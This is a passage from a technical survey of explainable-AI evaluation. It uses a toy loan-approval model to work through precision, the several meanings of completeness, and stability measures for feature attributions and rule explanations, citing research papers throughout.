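This is also precision, but it is calculated or has a statistical bound. With a threshold of 3/4 and all inputs equally likely, "income" explains the approval of (1,1,1). *Provably Precise, Succinct and Efficient Explanations for Decision Trees* reports that, for most inputs, such explanations are short enough to read, at about seven features, and still have good precision. For ensembles of trees and networks with weights of −1 and 1, *Locally-Minimal Probabilistic Explanations* (2023) estimates the probability by sampling or approximate counting, with a bound on the chance of a large error.

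Minimal explanations become harder to find, because adding a condition can now lower the probability. For the refused applicant (1,0,0) and a threshold of 0.6, even a rule without conditions passes, because the model refuses five of the eight possible applicants, which gives a precision of 5/8. Adding "steady income" lowers the precision to 1/4.

The algorithm that drops one feature at a time can therefore stop too early. Suppose it first tries to drop savings. The model refuses only half of the applicants with an income and no guarantor, so the algorithm keeps savings and, for the same reason, the guarantor. It then drops income. The pass ends with "no savings and no guarantor", although "no savings" alone has a precision of 3/4. Repeating the pass helps here, but in general it only leads to a set from which no single feature can be dropped, and that set may contain a smaller one that also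 meets the threshold.

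## The different meanings of completeness

The rule "steady income and savings, so approve" is sound because it has no exceptions on the loan model, but incomplete because it doesn't cover an applicant with an income and a guarantor, whom the model also approves. Researchers also use "complete" for attributions that add up to the model's output, for methods that can find evidence for whatever label the model predicts, and sometimes as a synonym for "faithful".

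### Attributions that add up

For attributions, completeness usually concerns a sum. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) calls a method complete if, for every model f, baseline distribution μ and input x,

φ₁ + … + φₙ = f(x) − E[ f(X) ], with X drawn from μ.

With a single baseline x′, additive completeness requires the attributions to sum to f(x) − f(x′). SHAP and integrated gradients both satisfy additive completeness, which game theorists call efficiency in the context of Shapley values.

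Sundararajan and colleagues describe the property as a sanity check that an attribution is fairly comprehensive. They think it matters most when people use a model's output as a number, such as an estimated insurance premium. Plain gradients fail the check. For example, the function min(x, 1) rises from 0 to 1 between a baseline of x = 0 and an input of x = 2. But the function is flat at the input, so the gradient there is 0 and the only feature gets no credit.

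Passing the check is much weaker evidence, because the check is a single equation with as many unknowns as there are features. For the loan applicant (1,1,1) and a baseline with no features, the Shapley values (2/3, 1/6, 1/6) add up to 1, but so do (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), (100, −50, −49) and the banker's explanation (1/2, 1/2, 0), which misdescribes the model. Sundararajan and colleagues note that adding up gradients along any path from the baseline to the input gives a complete attribution. The path that switches income first, then savings, then the guarantor gives (0, 1, 0), while switching income last gives (1, 0, 0).

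Even when the formula is fixed, the baseline can change everything:

| Baseline (income, savings, guarantor) | Score at the baseline | Shapley values for (1,1,1) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0,0) | 0 | (2/3, 1/6, 1/6) | 1 |
| (1,0,0) | 0 | (0, 1/2, 1/2) | 1 |
| (0,1,0) | 0 | (1, 0, 0) | 1 |
| average over all eight inputs | 3/8 | (11/24, 1/12, 1/12) | 5/8 |

With the baseline (1,0,0), the attribution explains why the model approved this applicant but would refuse someone who has only an income. Income cannot account for that difference because both people have one. Each row correctly explains a different comparison. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline with a score near zero, but three of these baselines score exactly zero and each gives a different attribution.

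*Sound Explanation for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Jia, Saowakon and colleagues, 2023) proves that no attribution method can combine completeness, invariance to the baseline and two further properties. A researcher who wants the same attribution whatever the baseline must therefore give up completeness or one of the other two properties.

Additive completeness can also conflict with faithfulness as measured by infidelity. The attribution (3/4, 1/4, 1/4) had the lowest infidelity when a test deleted each of the seven feature sets equally often, but it adds up to 5/4 and so fails the completeness check. The Shapley values pass the check but have higher infidelity.

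Attributions can add up exactly and still give credit to logically irrelevant features. *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods* (2023) makes this point about Shapley values in general. For the refused applicant (1,0,0), the Shapley values 5/24, −7/24 and −7/24 add up to −3/8, the difference between this applicant's score and the average. Income receives the 5/24 even though it is irrelevant to the refusal.

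### Rules that cover every case

For a set of rules, completeness concerns how many cases the rules reach. If every rule in the set concludes "approve", then

coverage completeness = Pr[ at least one rule applies to x, given that f(x) = approve ].

This is the recall of the rule set. Precision swaps the two events. With all eight inputs equally likely:

| Rules for "approve" | Precision | Recall |
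|---|---|---|
| no conditions | 3/8 | 1 |
| income | 3/4 | 1 |
| income and savings | 1 | 2/3 |
| income and savings; income and guarantor | 1 | 1 |

The rule "income and savings" covers the approvals (1,1,1) and (1,1,0) but misses (1,0,1). Adding the rule "income and guarantor" covers that one too. A rule without conditions would cover every approval, but it also covers every rejection, so recall is only informative alongside precision.

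Recall differs from the coverage that Anchors reports, which is the share of all inputs, approved or not, that meet a rule's conditions. The two are related by

recall = precision × coverage / Pr[ f(x) = approve ].

For "income and savings", that is 1 × 1/4 ÷ 3/8 = 2/3. No rule with perfect precision could have an Anchors coverage above 3/8 on this model, so a coverage of 1/4 is better than it may look.

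The last pair of rules in the table reproduces the model exactly, because the model refuses everyone the rules don't cover. Researchers who extracted rules from neural networks wanted the same result for much larger models. Garcez, Broda and Gabbay (2001), in *Symbolic knowledge extraction from trained neural networks*, proved that their algorithm is sound and complete for a class they call regular networks. The algorithm queries the network and uses an ordering of the inputs to avoid checking them all. In the loan model, for example, gaining a feature never turns an approval into a refusal, so once we know that the model approves (1,1,0), we needn't check (1,1,1).

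Other networks contain regular subnetworks. Garcez and colleagues extract rules from each subnetwork and combine them in a way that preserves soundness. The combined rules can still have gaps like the one in the "income and savings" example, but in their tests, the extracted rules had very high fidelity to the networks.

Completeness can also concern the list of reasons for a single prediction. In *Axiomatic Characterisations of Sample-based Explainers* (2024), a method may leave out a candidate reason E for an input x only if the dataset contains a counterexample:

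if E is not in the list for x, there is a y in the dataset that matches E and has f(y) ≠ f(x).

Suppose the dataset contains all eight loan applicants. For (1,1,1), a complete list must include "income and savings", "income and guarantor", and all three features together. A method that returns only "income and savings" is sound but incomplete, because "income and guarantor" also has no counterexample.

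The full description of an input can never have a counterexample, since only that input matches it. A complete list therefore always contains at least one explanation. It also contains redundant ones, which conflicts with the minimality that abductive explanations require. With a smaller dataset, the list can include false reasons. For example, if (1,0,0) is missing, nothing in the data contradicts "income, so approve", and a complete list has to include that reason.

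### An explanation for every output

Singh, Cyras and colleagues (2025), in *Correct Explanations and How to Define Them*, define soundness and completeness as properties of explaining in general. Explaining is sound if the model behaves as the explanations describe, and complete if the model's output can be explained for any input. They formulate both properties separately for rules, counterfactuals and feature importance, with at least one metric for each combination, and measure correctness by how well explanations do on these metrics.

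The loan model shows why the separate treatment is needed. For rules, "any inputs" includes refused applicants, so the two approval rules, which had perfect recall, cover only three of the eight inputs. Adding the rules "no income, so refuse" and "no savings and no guarantor, so refuse" covers all eight.

A counterfactual method that can change only one feature can explain seven of the eight decisions. It cannot explain the rejection of applicant (0,0,0), who would need both an income and either savings or a guarantor. Allowing changes to two features makes the method complete.

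Soundness for counterfactuals requires the suggested change to produce the desired outcome. In *Explainability Metrics and Properties for Counterfactual Explanation Methods* (2022), Singh, Cyras and Inam found that some of the counterfactuals in their experiments failed to reach the desired class. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) has a similar pair of axioms. Success requires at least one explanation for every query, and Weak Validity requires that adopting the suggested values changes the prediction.

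Completeness is harder to apply to feature importance. The Shapley formula and LIME both return numbers for every input, so they can explain any output in the sense that they always produce something. The difficulty is in judging soundness, because someone still has to decide what behaviour the numbers describe.

### Proofs that the model predicts a label

In logic, soundness and completeness are properties of a proof system. The simplest way to apply them to explanations is to treat the program that checks the explanations as the proof system. *FAME* (2026), which finds abductive explanations for neural networks, calls a verifier sound if everything it certifies is true, and complete if it can certify every valid explanation. Exact solvers are complete. Faster verifiers that calculate bounds on the network's output are sound but incomplete, since the bounds may be too loose to certify some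 valid explanations.

We can see this with the loan polynomial, income × (savings + guarantor − savings × guarantor). Suppose a verifier checks whether "income and savings" guarantees approval when the guarantor value g can be anything from 0 to 1. The output is 1 + g − g, which is always 1. But if the verifier bounds each term separately, it gets a range from 1 + 0 − 1 = 0 to 1 + 1 − 0 = 2. It cannot rule out a refusal, so it fails to certify a valid explanation.

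Gupta, Saunshi and colleagues (2022), in *New Definitions and Evaluations for Saliency Methods*, treat the saliency map itself as the proof. The statement to prove is that the network gives label a to image x, and its degree of truth is the probability f(x, a). To weigh the proof, they use g, the area under the insertion curve for label a (its average probability as the pixels return to a grey background). Their two scores are

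completeness(x, a) = min{ g / f(x, a), 1 },

soundness(x, a) = min{ f(x, a) / g, 1 },

with small floors that prevent labels of negligible probability from dominating. For each image they take the worst score over all the labels, and then average over images.

Standard insertion tests measure only how high g is for the predicted label. Gupta and colleagues argue that a high g is unconvincing if the same method can support other labels too. In their example, the network labelled a photograph of a bird correctly with a probability of at least 0.99 and gave "frog" a probability of at most 0.00001. Their method still found a mask of the same photograph for which g was about 0.71 for "frog". The positions of the grey pixels can themselves carry a signal, even though the mask adds no frog to the photograph.

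The loan model has the same weakness. For the approved applicant (1,1,1), revealing income, then savings, then the guarantor gives approval scores of 0, 1 and 1. Completeness for "approve" is their average, 2/3, which is the best any order can achieve. If the method has to support "refuse" instead, revealing savings and the guarantor before income makes the model refuse at the first two steps, so g is again 2/3, although the model's actual score for "refuse" is 0. Soundness is therefore close to 0. The background is part of the problem, because the model already refuses an applicant with no features. These scores depend on the background much as additive completeness depends on the baseline.

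In another of their examples, a network gives a photograph a probability of 0.67 for "desk" and 0.13 for "desktop computer". Gupta and colleagues compare three maps, taking the worse of the two labels each time:

| Map | Completeness | Soundness |
|---|---|---|
| Their method, strong smoothing | 0.97 | 0.89 |
| Their method, weak smoothing | 1 | 0.44 |
| Earlier method by Phang and others | 0.58 | 1 |

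The weakly smoothed map supports "desk" best, but the method's map for "desktop computer" raises that label's score from 0.13 to 0.29. A test that considers only the predicted label would not measure this increase.

Their method looks for a small set of pixels that still produces the chosen label when pasted onto a random training image. Smoothing penalises masks whose neighbouring pixels differ sharply, and the method also learns the mask at low resolution and enlarges it. Earlier researchers had used both techniques because they made masks look more natural. Gupta and colleagues found a reason that doesn't depend on human taste, in tests on 1,000 images from ten ImageNet classes:

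| Method | Insertion | Worst-case completeness | Worst-case soundness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random map | 0.45 | 0.38 | 0.69 |
| Gradient × input | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.80 |
| Phang and others | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Their method | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Their method, weaker smoothing | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.65 |
| Their method, full-resolution masks | 0.77 | 0.86 | 0.58 |

Higher is better in every column. The versions with fewer restrictions on the mask score better on insertion and completeness, and worse only on soundness. A simple linear model suggests why restrictions improve soundness. If some features push towards the predicted label and others push against it, a mask that shows only the opposing features will support the wrong label. Gupta and colleagues prove that if the features are randomly shuffled and the mask must be an unbroken stretch of a suitable length, then with high probability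 some stretch supports the right label and none supports the wrong one.

The random map's soundness of 0.69 shows that it is easy to do fairly well on soundness without explaining anything. The score only counts the evidence that a method produces for wrong labels, so a method that doesn't search for any has an advantage. The method by Phang and others computes one mask for the top label and returns it for every label. When Gupta and colleagues did the same with their own method, its soundness rose sharply and its completeness didn't fall. They call this cheating and suggest also checking how well a method supports the less likely labels. But the underlying difficulty is that soundness relies on the explanation method to find the evidence against itself.

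### An adversary who selects the features

Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers*, give that search to an adversary. Their system has three parts, with names borrowed from a type of interactive proof. Merlin sees the whole input and sends Arthur a few of its features, chosen to help Arthur name the correct class. Morgana also sends real features of the input, but chooses them to make Arthur name the wrong class. Arthur doesn't know who sent the features and may answer "Don't know!". The two requirements are

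completeness: in each class, Pr[ Arthur is right about Merlin's features ] ≥ 1 − ε_c,

soundness: in each class, Pr[ Arthur names the wrong class from Morgana's features ] ≤ ε_s.

Completeness without soundness would prove little, because Merlin and Arthur could develop a code. Suppose a dataset has pictures of boats and islands, and sea and sky appear equally often in both. Merlin could send a patch of sea for every boat and a patch of sky for every island. Arthur would always be right, although neither patch is evidence of the class. Morgana breaks the code by sending the sky from a picture of a boat. Arthur then has to stop relying on sea and sky, and Merlin has to send features that distinguish the classes.

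In the loan example, suppose the classes are the model's decisions and Merlin may send two features. Arthur can approve on seeing "income and savings" or "income and a guarantor", refuse on seeing "no income" or "no savings and no guarantor", and otherwise answer "Don't know!". Completeness and soundness are then both perfect. If Merlin may send only one feature, completeness and soundness conflict. If Arthur approves on seeing "income", Morgana can send that feature from applicant (1,0,0), whom the model refuses. If he doesn't, he can't safely approve anyone, because no other single feature guarantees that the model approves.

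Wäldchen and colleagues use the two error rates to bound the precision of Merlin's features, meaning the probability that another input with the same features belongs to the same class. The bound is

precision ≥ 1 − ε_c − (κ/α) ε_s / [ 1 − ε_c + (κ/(αB)) ε_s ].

B is the size of the larger class divided by the size of the smaller, and α compares how successfully Morgana finds Merlin's features with how successfully Merlin does. The quantity κ measures how much more concentrated a group of features can be in one class than in the other.

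An artificial dataset of 14 pictures shows why κ matters. One class has six pictures of a single fish, each a different fish, and one picture of all six fruits. The other class has six pictures of a single fruit, each a different fruit, and one picture of all six fish. Each fish and each fruit appears once in each class, so its precision is only 1/2. Merlin and Arthur can still agree that a fish means the first class and a fruit means the second. This fails only on the two pictures with six objects, one in each class, so ε_c and ε_s are both 1/7. With the correct value κ = 6, the bound gives a precision of at least 5/14, which is consistent with the actual 1/2. Assuming κ = 1 would give a false bound of 5/7.

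Nobody can yet confirm that κ is small for a complex dataset. Wäldchen and colleagues prove that it cannot exceed the number of possible features in an input, but that number is enormous if a feature can be any set of pixels. They conjecture that Merlin would find it hard to exploit such patterns even where they exist. Another of their theorems avoids κ by excluding some of the data. If Arthur plays as well as possible against a perfect Morgana and fails on a share ε of the inputs, then Merlin's features determine the class exactly on some subset containing at least 1 − ε of the data. Removing the two crowded pictures leaves such a subset. A perfect Morgana is feasible only for small inputs, such as those in a standard census dataset with 14 features, where there are 3,432 ways to choose seven.

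They also tested whether a developer could use the system to hide discrimination. They trained a classifier on census data to accept only men, let Merlin send one feature, and penalised Merlin for sending "sex". When they trained without requiring soundness, Merlin signalled men by sending "education" and women by sending "hours per week". When they required a soundness of at least 90%, Merlin went back to sending "sex" despite the penalty. A larger penalty stopped Merlin from sending "sex", but accuracy fell to 0.45, close to chance, so the classifier no longer discriminated.

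For this test, the researchers removed "relationship" and "marital status", which are strongly correlated with sex. Merlin could otherwise have used them to communicate a person's sex. The adversary stops Merlin from inventing a code but cannot remove correlations in the data.

On pairs of handwritten digits, such as 2 and 4, the measured precision never fell below the bound, which they calculated assuming moderate κ and α. The bound was close to the measured precision for large masks but dropped sharply for very small ones. Their theory covers only two classes.

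Completeness here is Arthur's accuracy on the true classes, whereas Gupta and colleagues compare their evidence with the network's own output. The guarantee applies to a classifier trained for this purpose and can't be transferred to the bank's existing model. An auditor who wants to check a bank's Arthur needs a Morgana at least as capable as the bank's Merlin.

### Completeness as information or faithfulness

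Some authors use "completeness" for what most others call faithfulness or fidelity. Markus and colleagues treat completeness as only one part of fidelity. They call an explanation complete if it provides enough information to compute the output for a given input.

The definition leaves open whether "a given input" means the input being explained or any input. If it means the input being explained, the attribution (2/3, 1/6, 1/6) is complete for anyone who knows that the baseline score is 0, but so is the incorrect attribution (100, −50, −49). If it means any input, neither attribution is complete, but the two approval rules together are.

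DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, takes a similar view in its catalogue of metrics, where a complete explanation ideally lets a person predict the output from the explanation alone. One of the catalogue's measures is consistency, as defined by Dasgupta and colleagues. An explainer can score perfectly on this measure with meaningless phrases.

*Explainability Fact Sheets* (2019) uses completeness to mean how well an explanation carries over to similar cases. *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (2020) uses the word in the same way, and suggests that counterfactual methods favour soundness while attribution methods favour completeness. For example, the statement that the model would refuse the applicant without the savings is true for (1,1,0), but not for (1,1,1), who also has a guarantor. In a theorem covered in a later section,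 completeness means that an explanation ranks every pair of features.

A method can pass one of these tests and fail another because they require it to account for different things. An exact sum accounts for an amount of output at one input, while recall accounts for a set of inputs. Here are some explanations of the approval of (1,1,1), with a baseline of (0,0,0) for the attributions:

| Explanation | Adds up to 1 | Share of approvals covered | Enough to work out this applicant's output |
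|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values (2/3, 1/6, 1/6) | yes | does not apply | yes, with the baseline score |
| Linear fit (3/4, 1/4, 1/4) | no | does not apply | yes, with the constant −1/4 |
| "Income" | does not apply | 1 | no |
| "Income and savings" | does not apply | 2/3 | yes |

The explanation "income" applies to every applicant the model approves, but it also applies to someone the model refuses, so it isn't enough to determine the model's decision for this applicant. Adding savings makes the explanation sufficient, but it then leaves out a third of the approvals.

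When software turns an attribution into text, completeness can mean how fully the text reports the attribution. *Explingo* (2024) uses a language model to grade these narratives from 0 to 2. A narrative gets 0 if it leaves out a feature, 1 if it names every feature but omits some values or directions, and 2 if it includes them all. *Explingo* adjusted the grading instructions until the grades matched human labels at least 95% of the time. Because the grader compares the narrative only with the attribution, a narrative that fully reports the banker's mistaken explanation could still get a 2.

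## Stability under changes of input, random seed, model and method

Suppose the loan applicant with a steady income, savings and a guarantor loses the guarantor. The model still approves the loan and the Shapley values still sum to 1, but they move from (2/3, 1/6, 1/6) to (1/2, 1/2, 0), which triples the credit for savings. Whether this counts as instability depends on what changes and what should stay the same. Researchers use "stability" for several combinations:

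| What changes | What should stay the same |
|---|---|
| The input, slightly | The explanation |
| The rationale, which gains features | The prediction that the model makes from it |
| The random numbers that the explanation method draws | The explanation |
| The model, after retraining | The explanation |
| The explanation method | The verdict on which model has the most stable explanations |

Taxonomies also differ in how they name these properties. Gawantka, Just and colleagues (2024) compare several in *A Novel Metric for Evaluating the Stability of XAI Explanations*. In one, "stability" refers to comparing explanations of similar inputs to one model, and "consistency" refers to comparing explanations from different models. In another, "continuity" means similar explanations for similar inputs, and "consistency" means identical explanations for identical inputs. Lundberg and Lee, and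 Dasgupta and colleagues, had already used "consistency" for two other properties.

### Small changes to the input

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, argued that similar inputs should get similar explanations. They measure this with a local Lipschitz estimate, named after a standard limit on how fast a function can change:

L(x) = max ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖, over all x′ within a distance ε of x.

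Here φ(x) is the attribution for input x, and the double bars denote length. The fraction is the distance the attribution moves per unit of change in the input, so lower values mean greater stability. For categorical data, which can't change by tiny amounts, the maximum is taken over nearby examples from the test set.

For the loan model, the smallest possible change is to switch one feature. These are the neighbours of (1,1,1), with a baseline of (0,0,0):

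| Neighbour | Prediction | Shapley values | Distance from (2/3, 1/6, 1/6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1,1,0) | approve | (1/2, 1/2, 0) | 0.41 |
| (1,0,1) | approve | (1/2, 0, 1/2) | 0.41 |
| (0,1,1) | refuse | (0, 0, 0) | 0.71 |

The estimate is 0.71 if it includes all three neighbours, but 0.41 if it includes only those with the same prediction. Later versions of the measure often use only neighbours with the same prediction, because an explanation should change when the prediction does.

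Yeh and colleagues leave out the division and call the result maximum sensitivity:

SENS(x) = max ‖φ(x′) − φ(x)‖, over all x′ within a distance r of x.

Dividing by the distance between inputs matters when an explanation changes abruptly. Between x = 0.99 and x = 1.01, the gradient of min(x, 1) falls from 1 to 0, which gives a Lipschitz ratio of 1/0.02 = 50. The ratio grows without limit as the two inputs approach 1 from either side, while the maximum sensitivity stays at 1. Many neural networks have gradients that jump in this way, so Yeh and colleagues prefer maximum sensitivity, which remains finite. It is also easier to estimate from random samples.

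The output of min(x, 1) rises by only 0.01 between those two inputs, so the gradient is far less stable than the model. The integrated gradients attribution with a baseline of 0 also changes by only 0.01, because with one feature it must equal the model's output minus its output at the baseline.

A maximum depends only on the worst neighbour, so Subhash and colleagues note that a few outliers can make a mostly smooth explanation look bad. They describe an average over random neighbours as the alternative. In the loan table, the average is 0.51. But the worst case matters if somebody is trying to mislead the reader. Subhash and colleagues describe attacks that search for an imperceptible change to an image that leaves the prediction unchanged but lowers the importance of the highest-ranked pixels. In a medical scan, this could draw attention away from a tumour.

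Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola found such cases without much difficulty. They changed a photograph of a bull mastiff almost imperceptibly, and the saliency map looked very different even though the classifier's probability only went from 0.7308 to 0.7307. In their tests, methods that perturb the input, such as LIME and SHAP, were mostly less stable than gradient methods. Part of LIME's measured instability may be noise. LIME draws new random samples on every run, so it can return different explanations for the same input, and dividing by the tiny distance between inputs magnifies that difference.

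Averaging an explanation over noisy copies of the input makes it more stable. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) proves that SmoothGrad, which does this with gradients, has a Lipschitz constant of at most

(largest gradient of f) / (2σ),

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. The same bound holds for a continuous version of LIME. For min(x, 1) with σ = 0.1, the bound is 5. The smoothed gradient falls from 0.54 to 0.46 between x = 0.99 and x = 1.01, a ratio of about 4. In the experiments of Yeh and colleagues, SmoothGrad halved the maximum sensitivity of gradient explanations on handwritten digits, from 0.56 to 0.28, and nearly halved it on ImageNet photographs, from 1.16 to 0.59. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, it stayed at 1.15.

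### Relative stability

Attributions from different methods come in different units, which makes their distances hard to compare. Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*, therefore use proportional changes:

relative input stability = max ‖(φ(x) − φ(x′)) / φ(x)‖ / max( ‖(x − x′) / x‖, ε_min ).

The divisions by φ(x) and x are done feature by feature, the outer maximum covers neighbours with the same predicted class, and the small number ε_min prevents division by zero. Despite the name, a high value means an unstable explanation. Two variants differ only in the denominator, where relative representation stability uses the proportional change in the network's internal values and relative output stability uses the change in its output scores.

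When the loan applicant loses the guarantor, the three attributions change by 25%, 200% and 100%, which gives a change of length 2.25. The input changes by 1, so the relative input stability for this neighbour is 2.25. The output doesn't change, so the relative output stability is 2.25 divided by a technical constant, ε_min. With ε_min at 0.001, the result is 2,250, which mostly reflects the constant.

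Relative representation stability depends on how the programmer wrote the model. If the program first computes "savings or guarantor", that internal value stays 1 after the loss, and the result is again 2.25/ε_min. If it computes "income and savings" and "income and guarantor" separately, the second value falls from 1 to 0, and the result is 2.25. Telling the two programs apart helps someone who wants explanations of the internal steps, but it conflicts with the axiom of implementation invariance.

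Agarwal and colleagues compared seven methods, including a random control, on credit, bail and income data. No method was completely stable. SmoothGrad did best on the representation and output variants.

### When an explanation should change

The new Shapley values in the loan example correctly describe the model, because savings matter more once there is no guarantor to replace them. The output is the same, but the model behaves differently around the two inputs. An attribution that stayed at (2/3, 1/6, 1/6) would credit a guarantor who no longer exists. Agarwal and colleagues argue more generally that an explanation should vary wherever the model's behaviour does.

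The gradient of min(x, 1) jumps at x = 1, and this jump correctly describes the slope. It misleads only a reader who uses the slope at 0.99 to predict how the function behaves at larger values of x. Subhash and colleagues therefore separate the sensitivity of the explanation from that of the model. A faithful explanation of a model that changes quickly may also have to change quickly.

Some explanations remain correct when the input changes. For example, the rule "income and savings, so approve" is valid both before and after the applicant loses the guarantor. The rule "income and a guarantor, so approve" is equally valid for the original applicant but no longer applies after the loss.

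Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola think the right amount of stability depends on the purpose of the explanation. They imagine an image classifier that relies partly on the object and partly on background noise, and the noise that matters varies from image to image. A developer debugging the classifier needs to see the noisy pixels. Someone who wants to learn about the objects as well as the classifier needs an explanation that leaves out the noisy pixels and may have to be more stable than the model. This choice resembles the one between being true to the model and being true to the data.

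### Features added to a rationale

Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, keep the input fixed and add features to the rationale. Their intuition is that adding information to a good explanation should rarely change the prediction. In one of their examples, LIME selects parts of a photograph from which a classifier still recognises a loggerhead sea turtle, but revealing three more patches changes the prediction to "coral reef".

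Let f(R) be the model's prediction when only the features in the rationale R are present. R is hard-stable with radius r if

f(R′) = f(R) for every R′ that adds at most r features to R.

Soft stability replaces this yes-or-no condition with a stability rate,

τᵣ = Pr[ f(R′) = f(R) ],

where R′ is equally likely to be any of those sets, including R itself. A rate of 1 is the same as hard stability. For the loan applicant (1,1,1), with absent features set to 0:

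| Rationale | Prediction from the rationale | Rate at radius 1 | Rate at radius 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| no features | refuse | 1 | 5/7 |
| income | refuse | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| savings, guarantor | refuse | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| income, savings | approve | 1 | 1 |
| all three | approve | 1 | 1 |

At radius 1, the rationale "income" can stay as it is, gain savings or gain the guarantor. Both additions turn the refusal into an approval, so the rate of 1/3 comes entirely from the unchanged rationale. Jin and colleagues mention an alternative that counts only additions of exactly k features, which would give "income" a rate of 0.

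The empty rationale is hard-stable at radius 1 because no single feature is enough for an approval. But it is useless, since it leads to a refusal, whereas the model approved this applicant. The definition compares each enlarged rationale with the original rationale, not with the full input, so a high rate is informative only if the rationale also reproduces the model's decision.

The guarantee is also weaker than that of an abductive explanation, which must hold whatever values the other features take. Hard stability only considers adding features with their actual values. For the refused applicant (1,0,0), the rationale "income" is hard-stable at every radius, because adding the facts that this person has no savings and no guarantor doesn't change the refusal. It is not an abductive explanation, because the same applicant with savings would have got the loan.

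### Certificates from sampling and from smoothing

With 196 image patches there are far too many possible additions to check, so Jin and colleagues estimate the rate. They draw N random enlargements and record the share that leaves the prediction unchanged. If

N ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²),

the estimate is within ε of the true rate with probability at least 1 − δ. For ε = δ = 0.1 this gives 149.8, so 150 samples are enough, regardless of how many features the input has. More precision is expensive: an error of at most 0.01 would take about 15,000 samples.

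Jin and colleagues also offer a certificate for hard stability, which requires every sample to agree and needs only N ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − ε) samples, or 22 when ε and δ are both 0.1. If all 22 agree, a reader can conclude with 90% confidence that at most a tenth of the enlargements change the prediction. This falls short of hard stability, which allows no exceptions and which sampling cannot establish unless it covers every case. They acknowledge that their guarantees are statistical and may not be enough where an adversary is involved.

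The earlier method, MuS, gives a guarantee without exceptions, but for a different model. It replaces the classifier with a smoothed one, which averages the original's outputs over copies of the input that keep each feature with probability λ. If p₁ and p₂ are the smoothed model's two highest class probabilities, the certified radius is

(p₁ − p₂) / (2λ).

The radius therefore cannot exceed 1/(2λ). Certifying two added features requires λ to be at most 1/4, which means hiding at least three quarters of the features on average.

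For the loan model, a guarantee for even one added feature requires λ to be at most 1/2. At λ = 1/2, smoothing keeps income half the time and at least one of the other two features three quarters of the time, so an applicant with all three features has a smoothed approval score of only 3/8. The smoothed model refuses every applicant, which makes every rationale perfectly stable but gives the wrong answer for all three applicants whom the original model approves.

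Milder smoothing reduces accuracy less. Jin and colleagues prove that smoothing shrinks the gap between 1 and their lower bound on the stability rate to λ times its original size. This raises the bound, but the rate itself may not change. With λ = 0.8, for example, the smoothed loan model makes the same decisions as the original, and "income" still has a stability rate of 1/3.

Jin and colleagues ran their experiments on 2,000 ImageNet photographs and 10,653 tweets. The rationale was always the top quarter of the features, or 49 of the 196 patches in an image. On images, LIME and SHAP had higher stability rates than the gradient methods, and all of them had higher rates than random selections. On tweets, the methods were hard to distinguish. Hard stability was a coarser measure than soft stability. One LIME rationale for an image classifier was hard-stable only up to radius 2, but its degree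 of soft stability could still be measured at larger radii. Smoothing with λ of at least 1/2 generally raised the rates and mostly preserved accuracy, especially for transformer models, whose training already includes random masking. The experiments covered only square patches and a single cut-off for choosing the rationale, and Jin and colleagues note that the results are sensitive to such choices.

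### Repeated runs of one method

Nothing about the model or the input has to change for LIME to give a new explanation, because each run draws new random copies of the input. Suppose that two runs on the loan model draw only four copies each:

| Run | Copies drawn, with the model's output | Fitted weights (income, savings, guarantor) |
|---|---|---|
| A | (1,1,1): 1, (0,1,1): 0, (1,0,1): 1, (1,1,0): 1 | (1, 0, 0) |
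| B | (1,1,1): 1, (0,0,0): 0, (1,0,0): 0, (1,1,0): 1 | (0, 1, 0) |

Both fits match their own samples perfectly but give very different explanations. LIME normally draws thousands of copies, so the differences are smaller in practice, though they can be larger for models with many features.

Visani, Bagli and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical stability indices for LIME*, define LIME as stable when repeated runs under the same conditions give statistically equal explanations. They warn that people often run it once and never notice the problem. Their Variables Stability Index (VSI) checks whether the runs select the same features. If every run selects p features, then

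VSI = average over all pairs of runs of (number of features that both runs selected) / p.

Their Coefficients Stability Index (CSI) computes a confidence interval for each weight in each run and checks whether the intervals for the same feature overlap across runs. If LIME may select two features of the loan model, it will choose income and then either savings or the guarantor, which are exactly tied. Chance breaks the tie, so about half of all pairs of runs share both features and the other half share only income, which gives a VSI of about 0.75. Drawing more samples won't raise the VSI. The CSI could still be high, because the weights could agree closely from run to run. A high CSI can also result from too few samples, because wide confidence intervals overlap more easily.

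Visani and colleagues discuss replacing the random copies with real training examples. This removes the randomness, but the fit may be poor where there are few examples. *OptiLIME* (2020) instead searches for the most stable explanation that still fits the model well enough near the input.

Other measures compare rankings. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026) averages the Spearman rank correlation over all pairs of runs:

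consistency = 2 / (R(R − 1)) × Σ ρ(φ_a, φ_b),

where R is the number of runs and the sum covers each pair a, b once. *Inpainting Insights* (2026) uses Kendall's W, which is 0 when the runs' rankings don't agree at all and 1 when they are identical. Over ten runs on each of 100 images, LIME averaged 0.889. Two variants that fill the removed regions with realistic content averaged 0.852 and 0.723, so making the altered images more natural did not make the explanations more repeatable. These figures cover only the ten regions with the largest average weights, where agreement is likely to be highest.

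Gawantka and colleagues calculate a confidence interval for each feature's average attribution, the mean ± 1.96 × s/√c, where s is the standard deviation over c runs. The interval narrows as c grows, even if individual runs vary just as much. It shows how precisely the average is estimated, so it is useful for comparing methods only when they have the same number of runs.

Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026), in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, ask how much of a ranking a reader can trust. They run a method 50 times and estimate the distribution of each feature's attribution. The distance between two distributions p and q is

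d(p, q) = 1 − ∫ min(p, q) / ∫ max(p, q),

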